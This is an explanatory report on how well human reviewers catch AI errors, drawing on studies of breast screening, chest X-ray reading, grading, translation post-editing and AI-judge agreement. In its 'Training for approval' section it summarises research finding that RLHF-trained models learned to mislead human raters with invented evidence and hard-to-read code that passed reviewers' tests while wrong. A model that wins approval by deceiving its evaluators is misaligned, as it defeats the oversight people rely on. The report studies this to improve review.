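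The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, while they dismissed none that a radiologist had marked correctly. As first readers, the AI and the radiologists had found almost the same share of cancers, 83.6% and 84.3%. After the second reading, the share was 85.2% when the AI had gone first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. The 13 dismissals more than account for that gap. (The paper's abstract presents the 85.2% as the AI's own result.) Second readers were evidently more willing to overrule the AI than to overrule a radiologist, whether the AI was right or wrong.

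A second reader's review raised overall accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8% when the AI read first and from 84.5% to 85.0% when a human did. When checking the AI, the second reader therefore corrected far more errors than they introduced, but final accuracy was still lower than when a human read first.

### Does it matter who gave the answer?

Even if radiologists doubt an AI more than a colleague, the 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did not. Each teacher graded a pupil's exercise that came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were right, so the correct grade was easy to work out. The study randomly varied whether the correct grade was 8 or 2, and whether the suggestion appeared to come from an AI or a colleague.

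The suggested grade was always three points off. The next table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own grades were from the correct one.

| Correct grade | Suggestion labelled as a colleague's | Suggestion labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (suggestion too harsh) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 (suggestion too generous) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a suggestion was too harsh, teachers left more of its error in place if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 14%. When the suggestion was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval includes moderate effects in either direction.

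Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh grades mainly to teachers seeing the AI as competent and accountable. This explanation is weak because they asked teachers for these opinions only after the grading, and because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the grade was harsh or generous.

Under either label, teachers' grades were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the correct grade, even though the answers were already marked right or wrong. The label mattered less than this remaining error. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers stayed close to the suggested mark whoever had supposedly given it. That is plausible, but no group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the error may come from teachers' own habits, such as a reluctance to give anyone 2 out of 10.

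The radiologists in Strasbourg may have been more critical because they knew more about the AI. Before starting, they received a page on its accuracy and common mistakes, and they practised on ten cases. The teachers knew only that the grade came from an AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can go wrong even when they weigh the AI's answer carefully. The answer rests on the same image or document they have just read, so if they treat it as new evidence, they count the same information twice. Economists call this correlation neglect.

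*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show how much can depend on whether human and AI errors are independent. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. In a million people, the doctor flags 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a flag from the doctor alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's, both flag 490 ill people and about 100 healthy ones, so a flag from both means an 83% chance.

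Now suppose that for some patients the AI's verdict is the same as the doctor's because both respond to the same feature in the scan. For all other patients, the two verdicts remain independent.

| How often the AI repeats the doctor | Ill people with both flags | Healthy people with both flags | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 490 | 100 | 83% |
| For 10% of people | 511 | 1,089 | 32% |
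| For 50% of people | 595 | 5,045 | 11% |
| Always | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |

A doctor who ignores the correlation will believe the figure in the top row even when another row is correct. Even a little repetition makes that belief badly wrong, because false alarms are rare and two independent ones on the same person would be much rarer. If the AI repeats the doctor's answer for one person in ten, about two-thirds of the people they both flag are healthy.

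A doctor who sees nothing on a scan and learns that the AI found nothing either may mistakenly conclude that disease is extremely unlikely. The doctor knows only that the image shows no obvious sign of it.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that looked for this mistake in 227 radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability that patients had particular problems visible on a chest X-ray. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's probability estimate, the patient's clinical history or both. Since many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

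The AI, an academic model from 2019 that saw only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its estimates, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average was again flat because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a problem was absent, and less accurate when it gave a middling probability. They also did worse with the AI on cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong when working alone.

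Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists might have combined the AI's estimate with their own. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its estimate as independent of theirs. Giving the AI too little weight would, on its own, only have reduced the benefit of seeing its estimate, but ignoring the overlap between the two estimates can move radiologists in the wrong direction.

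For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI, looking at the same image, puts it at 30%. A sensible combination would probably lie somewhere between the two. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so anyone who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will take it as a further sign of disease. The arithmetic uses odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

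AI's odds ÷ usual odds = (0.3 / 0.7) ÷ (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 3.9

The radiologist's own odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 3.9 gives a probability of 79%, higher than either the radiologist's or the AI's estimate. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight (on a logarithmic scale), which would lower the probability to about 59%. That is still further from the AI's estimate than the radiologist's original 50%, and most likely further from the truth.

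When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a problem was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists might be unwilling to rule anything out, perhaps for fear of being sued.

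Because radiologists combined the two opinions so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone. This may not apply to every radiologist, since 48% improved with the AI's help. The specialists who supplied the answers treated as correct read the same X-rays, so the experiment can't detect errors they shared with the AI and the participants.

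Other reviewers may misuse an AI for different reasons. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring described a related experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. The main problem in that experiment was that people overestimated their own knowledge.

### When more information makes decisions worse

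For someone who reasons perfectly, an extra opinion can't hurt on average, because they can always ignore it. Amin and colleagues model what happens when a person reasons imperfectly. They show that the benefit of seeing an AI's answer has two parts:

benefit = value of the AI's added information − loss through misuse

The added information is what a perfect reasoner could gain from the AI's answer beyond what the person already knows. The loss through misuse is the extra error from combining that answer badly with the person's own knowledge. If the loss is larger than the gain, the person would do better without the AI.

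To calculate both parts, Amin and colleagues imagine that the person and the AI each estimate a number from a set of clues. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It measures shared information, which is related to error overlap but not the same. The person knows how accurate they and the AI each are, but assumes that they have no clues in common.

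The accuracy of each side enters the model as its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Write p₀ for the precision of what everyone knows in advance, p_H for the person's and p_A for the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. Then

average squared error of the person alone = 1 / (p₀ + p_H)

average squared error of the person with the AI = 1/T + 2λp_A / T²

If the clues really were separate, the total error would be 1/T. The other term is the error that overlap adds. The table applies the formulas to a case where p₀ and p_H both equal 1 and the person already knows two-thirds of the AI's clues. The last column shows how well a perfect reasoner would do with the same clues.

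| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting twice | Person with AI, reasoning perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The weak AI in the top row makes the person slightly worse. Its added information improves the result by about 0.006, but double counting worsens it by about 0.016. The pair does best relative to either working alone when the AI is as precise as the person. With the strongest AI, the pair does worse than the AI alone, although a perfect reasoner would still improve slightly on the AI.

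In this model, a weak AI does harm whenever the person already has more than half of the AI's clues. With less overlap, even a person who counts the shared clues twice benefits from seeing the AI's answer. With very high overlap (above 75% in this example), the pair never beats its better member.

Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of information. If so, a more accurate AI would not by itself make the reviewer's contribution more distinct. This is an assumption about how an AI acquires its clues, and they have not measured overlap in any real occupation. Their reviewer differs from Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, who not only counted shared evidence twice but also gave the AI too little weight. Giving the AI less weight would reduce the harm from a weak AI but lose more of what a strong one could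 add.

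## Does human review catch less as AI errors become rarer?

Amin and colleagues expect the overlap between a person and an AI to stay roughly constant as the AI improves. A less optimistic argument is that a better AI leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to find, but those errors are harder to catch. It has four steps:

1. As an AI improves, it stops failing on cases that people find easy before it stops failing on cases they find hard.
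2. The errors it still makes are therefore mostly on hard cases.
3. People often fail on those cases too.
4. The catch rate therefore falls as the AI's accuracy rises.

This is a selection argument. The reviewer works as before, but the errors that reach them are no longer a typical mixture. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns that reviewers may also become less vigilant when errors are rare, but that is a separate cause of missed errors.

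### An improving AI and an unchanged reviewer

The earlier example of hard and easy cases shows how large the effect could be. In that example, 2% of cases are hard. The reviewer fails on 80% of the hard cases and 8.5% of the easy ones, and the AI fails on 40% of the hard ones. Keep all of that fixed and lower only the AI's failure rate on easy cases. In 100,000 cases, the result is:

| AI's failure rate on easy cases | AI errors | Share of them on hard cases | Errors left after review | Catch rate |
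|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,700 | 14% | 1,057 | 81% |
| 0.2% | 996 | 80% | 657 | 34% |
| 0% | 800 | 100% | 640 | 20% |

The AI's error rate falls from 5.7% of cases to 0.8%. The share of cases still wrong after review falls only from 1.06% to 0.64%, because the reviewer was already catching most of the errors that the better AI no longer makes.

An old measurement of the catch rate would be misleading here. Suppose a manager tests the reviewer with the first AI, finds a catch rate of 81%, and assumes it still applies after two upgrades. The manager would expect about 150 errors to remain in 100,000 cases, but 640 would remain.

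### When the conclusion fails

In this example, the reviewer catches 91.5% of errors on easy cases and 20% of errors on hard ones. The overall catch rate is an average of the two:

catch rate = 91.5% × share of AI errors on easy cases + 20% × share of AI errors on hard cases

The number of errors does not appear in this formula, only the mix. Rarer errors are therefore not always harder to catch. The next table starts from the AI in the middle row above and improves it in several ways:

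| Change to the AI | AI errors | Errors left after review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 996 | 657 | 34% |
| Never fails on easy cases | 800 | 640 | 20% |
| Fails a tenth as often on all cases | 100 | 66 | 34% |
| Fails a tenth as often on hard cases only | 276 | 81 | 71% |
| Never fails on hard cases | 196 | 17 | 91.5% |

If the AI's remaining errors all fall on easy cases, as in the last row, the reviewer catches nearly all of them, even though errors are rarer than before. If the AI improves by the same factor on every kind of case, the catch rate doesn't change.

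The selection argument therefore holds only if the AI's failure rate falls by a larger factor on easy cases than on hard ones. Gains in percentage points can be misleading. If the failure rate drops from 40% to 20% on hard cases and from 5% to 2.5% on easy ones, the hard cases show a much larger gain in points, but both rates have halved, so the mix of hard and easy cases among the errors stays the same.

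### Mistakes learned from people

AI errors may persist in the cases where people also fail, partly because people supply much of the training material. Shi and colleagues warn that when people review AI output under time pressure, developers can inadvertently train the reviewers' mistakes into the next model.

A model is more likely to learn some of its labellers' mistakes than others. Suppose the people who label a set of contracts get 10% of them wrong, 8% through random slips and 2% because of a type of clause that nearly everyone misreads. A model that learns the usual answer for each type of clause can avoid most of the slips, because correct labels outnumber them, but it will learn the misreading as the right answer. It would then be wrong on about 2% of contracts. That makes it much more accurate than the labellers, but a reviewer who misreads the clause as they did would catch almost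 none of its errors.

Quality control does not necessarily remove such mistakes. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 quality-checked human annotations about research papers, with help from the model GPT-4.1 mini, and found that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors were the same: annotators had recorded human-written material as the work of a model. A model could easily learn a repeated mistake like that, although the researchers did not train one to test this.

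Models don't have to inherit human mistakes. Developers can label scans with biopsy results, or label programs by running them, which gives the model information that the people judging those scans or programs may not have had.

### Training for approval

Training can also remove the errors people notice and leave the rest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Raters mark answers down only for errors they notice, so the training does not penalize errors they overlook.

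Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run it on their own tests.

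For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two rating predictors, one trained on judgements of this task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two very simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests. The table shows how often people declined to accept a wrong answer, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

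| Training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predictor for this task | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general predictor | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, simple tests | 70% | 52% |

Since the problems are the same in both columns, a shift towards harder cases can't explain the drop. The models also barely improved in accuracy, so their errors became harder to catch without becoming much rarer. After training, the question-answering model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote.

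When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem. The size of the effect may not carry over to current AI, since these were small models from 2023 and the reviewers had little time.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) later found that people who evaluated AI answers responded more to fluent language than to accuracy. They skimmed for keywords, struggled to spot contradictions, and sometimes filled gaps in an answer themselves. This supports the idea that approval is a weak training signal, but the study did not test the effects of training a model on approval.

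### Errors on cases that people find easy

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued almost the opposite of the selection argument in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, but according to Schneier and Sanders, language models' mistakes are spread much more evenly, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats.

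If AI errors were spread evenly across cases, most would fall on easy cases, because most cases are easy. In the example, an AI that failed on 1% of cases regardless of difficulty would make 980 errors on easy cases and 20 on hard ones, and the reviewer would catch about 90% of the 1,000 errors. Review would then work about as well as the multiplication rule predicts.

Schneier and Sanders's essay contains no measurements. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and reformatting information. For each question, the researchers estimated what percentage of people would fail.

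Almost without exception, the models failed more often as questions became harder for people, so their errors were not spread evenly. But they also failed on very simple questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. That contradicts the first step of the selection argument, at least for those two models. (On science questions, GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.)

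In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On the other tasks, no level of difficulty was safe, because people accepted too many wrong answers even to easy questions. They also didn't reject more answers as questions got harder, although the models were wrong more often.

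The models in that study are old, and it excluded systems built for extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such errors still occurred, but not how often.

Other research has found clear differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models solving word puzzles missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, while over 80% of people found them. A reviewer would have to notice that such a word was missing from the model's list, which may be harder than spotting a wrong word on it.

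*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found the opposite mismatch. Many questions that students found difficult were trivial for the models. When an AI improves on such questions, it stops making errors that people would have missed, so reviewers catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

The overlap may also depend on the task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) had people and models judge 999 images to detect synthetic legal evidence. The correlation between people's correct answers and each model's was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

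### Tests on stronger models

A direct test of the selection argument would give the same cases to people and to a series of successively better models. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) comes close to this with 200 Dutch puzzles, each giving three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a legal profession all lead to *advocaat*. Nine native speakers supplied three answers per puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right.

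The study reports each model's accuracy on puzzles that none, one, two or all three people solved. From those figures, we can calculate how often people were right on the puzzles each model got wrong:

| Model | Model's accuracy | People right on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct | 7% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 70% | 36% |
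| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 79% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 89% | 29% |

The selection argument predicts this pattern. The last figure is imprecise because Sol got only about 22 puzzles wrong. Roughly half of those were among the 43 puzzles that none of the three people had solved, although Sol solved most of the 43.

The share of AI errors on which people are right may not fall much further. Yule's Q, which measures how strongly human and AI errors are associated, is about 0.5 for GPT-4o and for each of the more accurate models in the table. The share was lower for the more accurate models even though the association hardly changed. Q may not stay at 0.5, but if it did, the share would level off at about 28%, however rare the AI's errors became.

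These people were solving puzzles, not checking a model's answers, and checking should be easier here. Of the 25 errors Sol made in one run, seven were missing answers and 16 were words that failed to fit at least one clue. A reviewer who tried the word against each clue could notice many of these errors, even without finding the right word.

Other tests also suggest that people struggle with the problems that fairly accurate models get wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People were right on 82.5% of the problems that R1 got right, but on only 47.8% of those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. The second figure is also a rough estimate, because overall accuracy figures imply that R1 failed on only about 17 problems.

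Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, had much better data on what people find hard. They used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, with failure rates based on hundreds of thousands of candidates. They tested models with little or no reasoning and again with more. Averaged across models, the error rates were:

| Share of candidates who failed | Models' error rate, little or no reasoning | Models' error rate, more reasoning | Reduction |
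|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 54% | 17% | 3.2-fold |
| 51–75% | 68% | 30% | 2.2-fold |
| 76–100% | 75% | 41% | 1.8-fold |

The gains in percentage points are similar at all three levels, but the error rate fell by the largest factor on the easiest problems, as the selection argument requires. The hardest group's share of all errors rose from about 27% to 35%. These averages compare different amounts of reasoning, not successive generations of AI, though more reasoning is one way AI has improved.

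Individual models can depart from the average. Park and colleagues counted the problems on which each model did worse than the exam candidates. Reasoning reduced that number most among the hard problems for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and among the easy ones for Claude Sonnet 4, although the two models reached similar accuracy. More reasoning also created some errors on easier problems. On one problem that 62% of candidates solved, GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly when it reasoned briefly but was wrong in all five attempts when it reasoned more.

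### Reviewers who work with a better AI

Most of these studies compare answers that people and models gave separately. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) measured how people's corrections changed after an AI improved. In 2014, 43 Japanese students corrected Google's translation of a short English text. Yamada repeated the exercise with 28 similar students after Google switched to a better type of translation system.

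| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the machine translation | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors left by the average student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate | 78% | 68% |

The newer system made about a third as many major errors, and the students caught a smaller share of them. Yamada suggests that its errors were harder to correct because they looked more like human errors. The final translations still contained less than half as many major errors as before. If the catch rate had stayed at 78%, about 2.2 errors would have remained instead of 3.2.

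This is one of the few direct comparisons, but it used a single text. The newer translation had only ten errors, so one error that every student missed would lower the catch rate by ten points.

A better AI may also make smaller errors, which people are more likely to accept. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI that scores teaching videos, and planted wrong scores among its results. Experts caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If improvement removes the largest errors first, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors even if the cases are no harder, though the errors they miss will probably do less harm.

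### Error rates below 1%

Direct measurements are scarce for AI that is wrong less than 1% of the time, partly because researchers need many cases to find enough errors. The most accurate model in Park and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro, got 99.4% of the exam problems right. Its errors, about two in total, are too few to show whether it fails on the same problems as people.

The Norwegian breast-screening data are more informative because they cover about a million examinations. When the AI flagged half of them instead of a tenth, the share of unflagged examinations with a cancer fell from about 0.17% to 0.07%. But the share of those cancers that radiologists had also missed rose from 72% to 94%.

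This follows the selection argument closely, but lowering the cut-off differs from improving the AI because it leaves fewer cancers unflagged but causes many more false alarms. Also, some of the missed cancers were invisible at screening.

Face recognition has reached similarly low error rates. In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, reported that when the best programs searched a database of 12 million people using good portraits, they failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. These failures came largely from ageing, facial injuries and poor images, which probably make recognition hard for people too.

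People who review the results of such searches also have an unusually hard task, because the software has picked out the faces that look most alike. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes an experiment in which the average person was wrong on half of these decisions and chose the wrong face 40% of the time. The experiment did not measure how often people can correct the rare failures of the best programs.

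## What makes a second check worth more?

A second check removes more errors if the checker is more accurate or fails on different cases from the AI. Sometimes an organisation has to choose between these two qualities. In the example of hard and easy cases, the AI was wrong on 1% of cases. The reviewer failed on only 10% of cases but still left 0.66% wrong, because the same cases were hard for both. A checker who fails on 30% of cases, but independently of the AI, would leave only 0.3% wrong. An independent checker would leave fewer errors than this reviewer at any failure rate below 66%.

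A less accurate checker has other drawbacks. Someone who misses 30% of errors will probably also object to many right answers, and 99% of the AI's answers are right. If the checker objected to 5% of those, 100,000 cases would produce about 4,950 false alarms and 700 real catches. Someone more reliable would have to settle these disputes, and if that person shares the AI's blind spots, they may side with the AI when it is wrong.

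### Reading the case first

Blind reading prevents the AI's answer from swaying the reviewer. In an earlier example, a reviewer missed 51% of the AI's errors after seeing its answers and 40% when working alone. Blind reading would therefore reduce the share of missed errors by 11 percentage points, but the reviewer would still miss 40%.

The largest study of blinding, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), examined pairs of human readers using records of 1,119,191 women in England, where the screening software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. When the first reader recalled a woman for tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. When the first reader did not recall her, blinding made almost no difference to the second reader's decision. Seeing the first reader's decision therefore seems mainly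 to have led second readers to repeat false alarms. Blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls (3.96% of women compared with 4.16%) and no clear change in the number of cancers found. But blinding may not have caused the fall in recalls, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, and blinding the second reader can't affect the first.

Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study with a larger effect. Screening found 83% of cancers when second readers were blinded and 76% when they were not, but blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch programme had no third opinion to settle disagreements.

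Neither study involved an AI. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* comes closer. In its experiments, people compared two faces shown with a label that either gave a verdict or marked the pair as unresolved. They generally did worse with a wrong verdict than with no verdict.

The main drawback of blind reading is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole job. Having the AI check the person can be quicker. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran an AI on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported on. The software compared its findings with the written reports and flagged 5,289 discrepancies. A radiologist working for the software's maker dismissed all but 47, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of those as important misses.

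That is about 150 flags for each confirmed miss, but the first radiologist got through all of them in under five hours, at about three seconds each. At that speed, the radiologist may have dismissed some real misses. The study also couldn't count findings that both the AI and the original radiologist had missed.

The reviewer can also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a person lists the answers they consider plausible and the AI revises the list. The user sets one limit on how often the AI may drop a right answer the person listed, and another on how often it may fail to add one the person missed. The second limit in effect caps joint errors. An algorithm adjusts the AI's lists to stay within both limits, which requires someone to reveal the true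 answer after each problem. The guarantee covers the list, not the person's final choice, and an AI can meet strict limits by offering a very long list.

### New information and different methods

New information can make a hard case easy. If a tumour is too faint to see on a mammogram, a second look at the mammogram won't help much, but an ultrasound or a biopsy might. If an extra test lowered the reviewer's failure rate on the hard cases in the example from 80% to 20%, the errors left after review would fall from 657 to 177. Making the reviewer perfect on easy cases instead would remove only 17 errors.

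Breast screening depends on such tests. Only about 21% of the women recalled in Cooper and colleagues' study turned out to have cancer, and further tests cleared most of the others. Women who aren't recalled don't get these tests, so the tests correct false alarms but don't find missed cancers. To catch errors that both the AI and the reviewer miss, someone has to order the extra test for cases that look fine, perhaps for a random sample or a type of case known to be difficult.

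Useful information may already be on file. The hospital radiologists in Topff and colleagues' study rejected three of the 47 flagged findings because earlier X-rays, which the software maker's radiologist did not have, showed the same thing unchanged. But more information doesn't guarantee a large gain. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, patients' clinical histories reduced radiologists' average error by only 4%.

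A second check can also be worth more if it uses a different method. A reviewer who only reads a program may be convinced by the same plausible but mistaken line that convinced the AI, while running the program on a suitable input exposes the mistake. Proof-checking software tests every step of a formal proof mechanically, so it rejects a step that is persuasive but invalid.

These methods also miss some errors. Running a program reveals errors only on the inputs someone thinks to try, and some of the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed every test the reviewer wrote. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement expresses the original problem. If the AI and the person have both misread the problem, the check will succeed even though the answer is wrong.

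### Evidence without a verdict

Some checks need research that a reviewer has little time for, so it makes sense to let the AI do part of it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI's work to show reviewers. Their AI checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

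They then gave separate groups of paid raters different parts of this output. These results are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident:

| Raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The quotations alone may have been safer because a quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

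Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their mixed results. AI suggestions helped when they directed raters to the relevant part of a text, but didn't help when checking a suggestion took more effort than answering the question unaided.

When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made raters significantly worse.

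### Choosing which cases people see

A reviewer's time is most useful on cases where people do better than the AI. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's answer when it was confident and used a majority vote of raters for the other 280 sentences.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided raters on the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with raters who saw quotations on the 280 | 91.3% |

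This is one of the clearer successes in combining people with a more accurate AI, but the table probably overstates how much the quotations helped, because the raters in the last row came from a pool that had taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, practised raters with no help from the AI brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, so practice may account for about half of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%.

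This method can't correct errors that the AI makes confidently, because no person sees them. The percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, of which only about 111 were among the 280 that went to people. The other 125 make up about three-quarters of the errors left in the best arrangement. Even if the raters had been perfect, accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

To do better, the organisation needs a signal that identifies the AI's confident errors. The AI's own confidence can't do that, because a mistake it repeats in nearly all of 50 runs looks just like a well-established fact. Sending people more cases would catch some of these errors, but it would also give them more cases on which the AI is better than they are.

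Confidence is often a weak signal of whether an answer is right. Shi and colleagues report that when one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For Gemini the figure was 68%. This helps explain why their 260 routing set-ups did slightly worse on average than the better single source.

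A signal from outside the AI could help, such as a failed test or a conflict with a trusted database. A second AI that disagrees with the first could also help, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

### Is another AI a better checker than a person?

An AI checker is cheap and doesn't get bored, and on many tasks it is more accurate than the available human reviewers. But it may be more likely than they are to repeat the first AI's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

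Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. This affects grading when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another, because any wrong answer they share counts as right. Every model used as a grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked some of their right answers wrong.

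Goel and colleagues found a related bias when models judged written answers without an answer key. All nine judges they tested favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

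Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average phi between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, a phi of 0.56 means each misses about 60% of the other's errors.

Using a different company's model did not solve this. Across six leading models, phi averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

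Hossain and colleagues' data also illustrate the trade between accuracy and diversity. Between a leading model and a small open one, phi was only 0.07. The next table uses their average accuracy and phi to estimate what each kind of checker would do with 1,000 judgements by a leading model, 110 of them wrong:

| Checker | Checker's own error rate | Errors caught | Right answers disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
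| Another leading model | 11% | 55 | 55 |
| A small open model | 34% | 62 | 292 |

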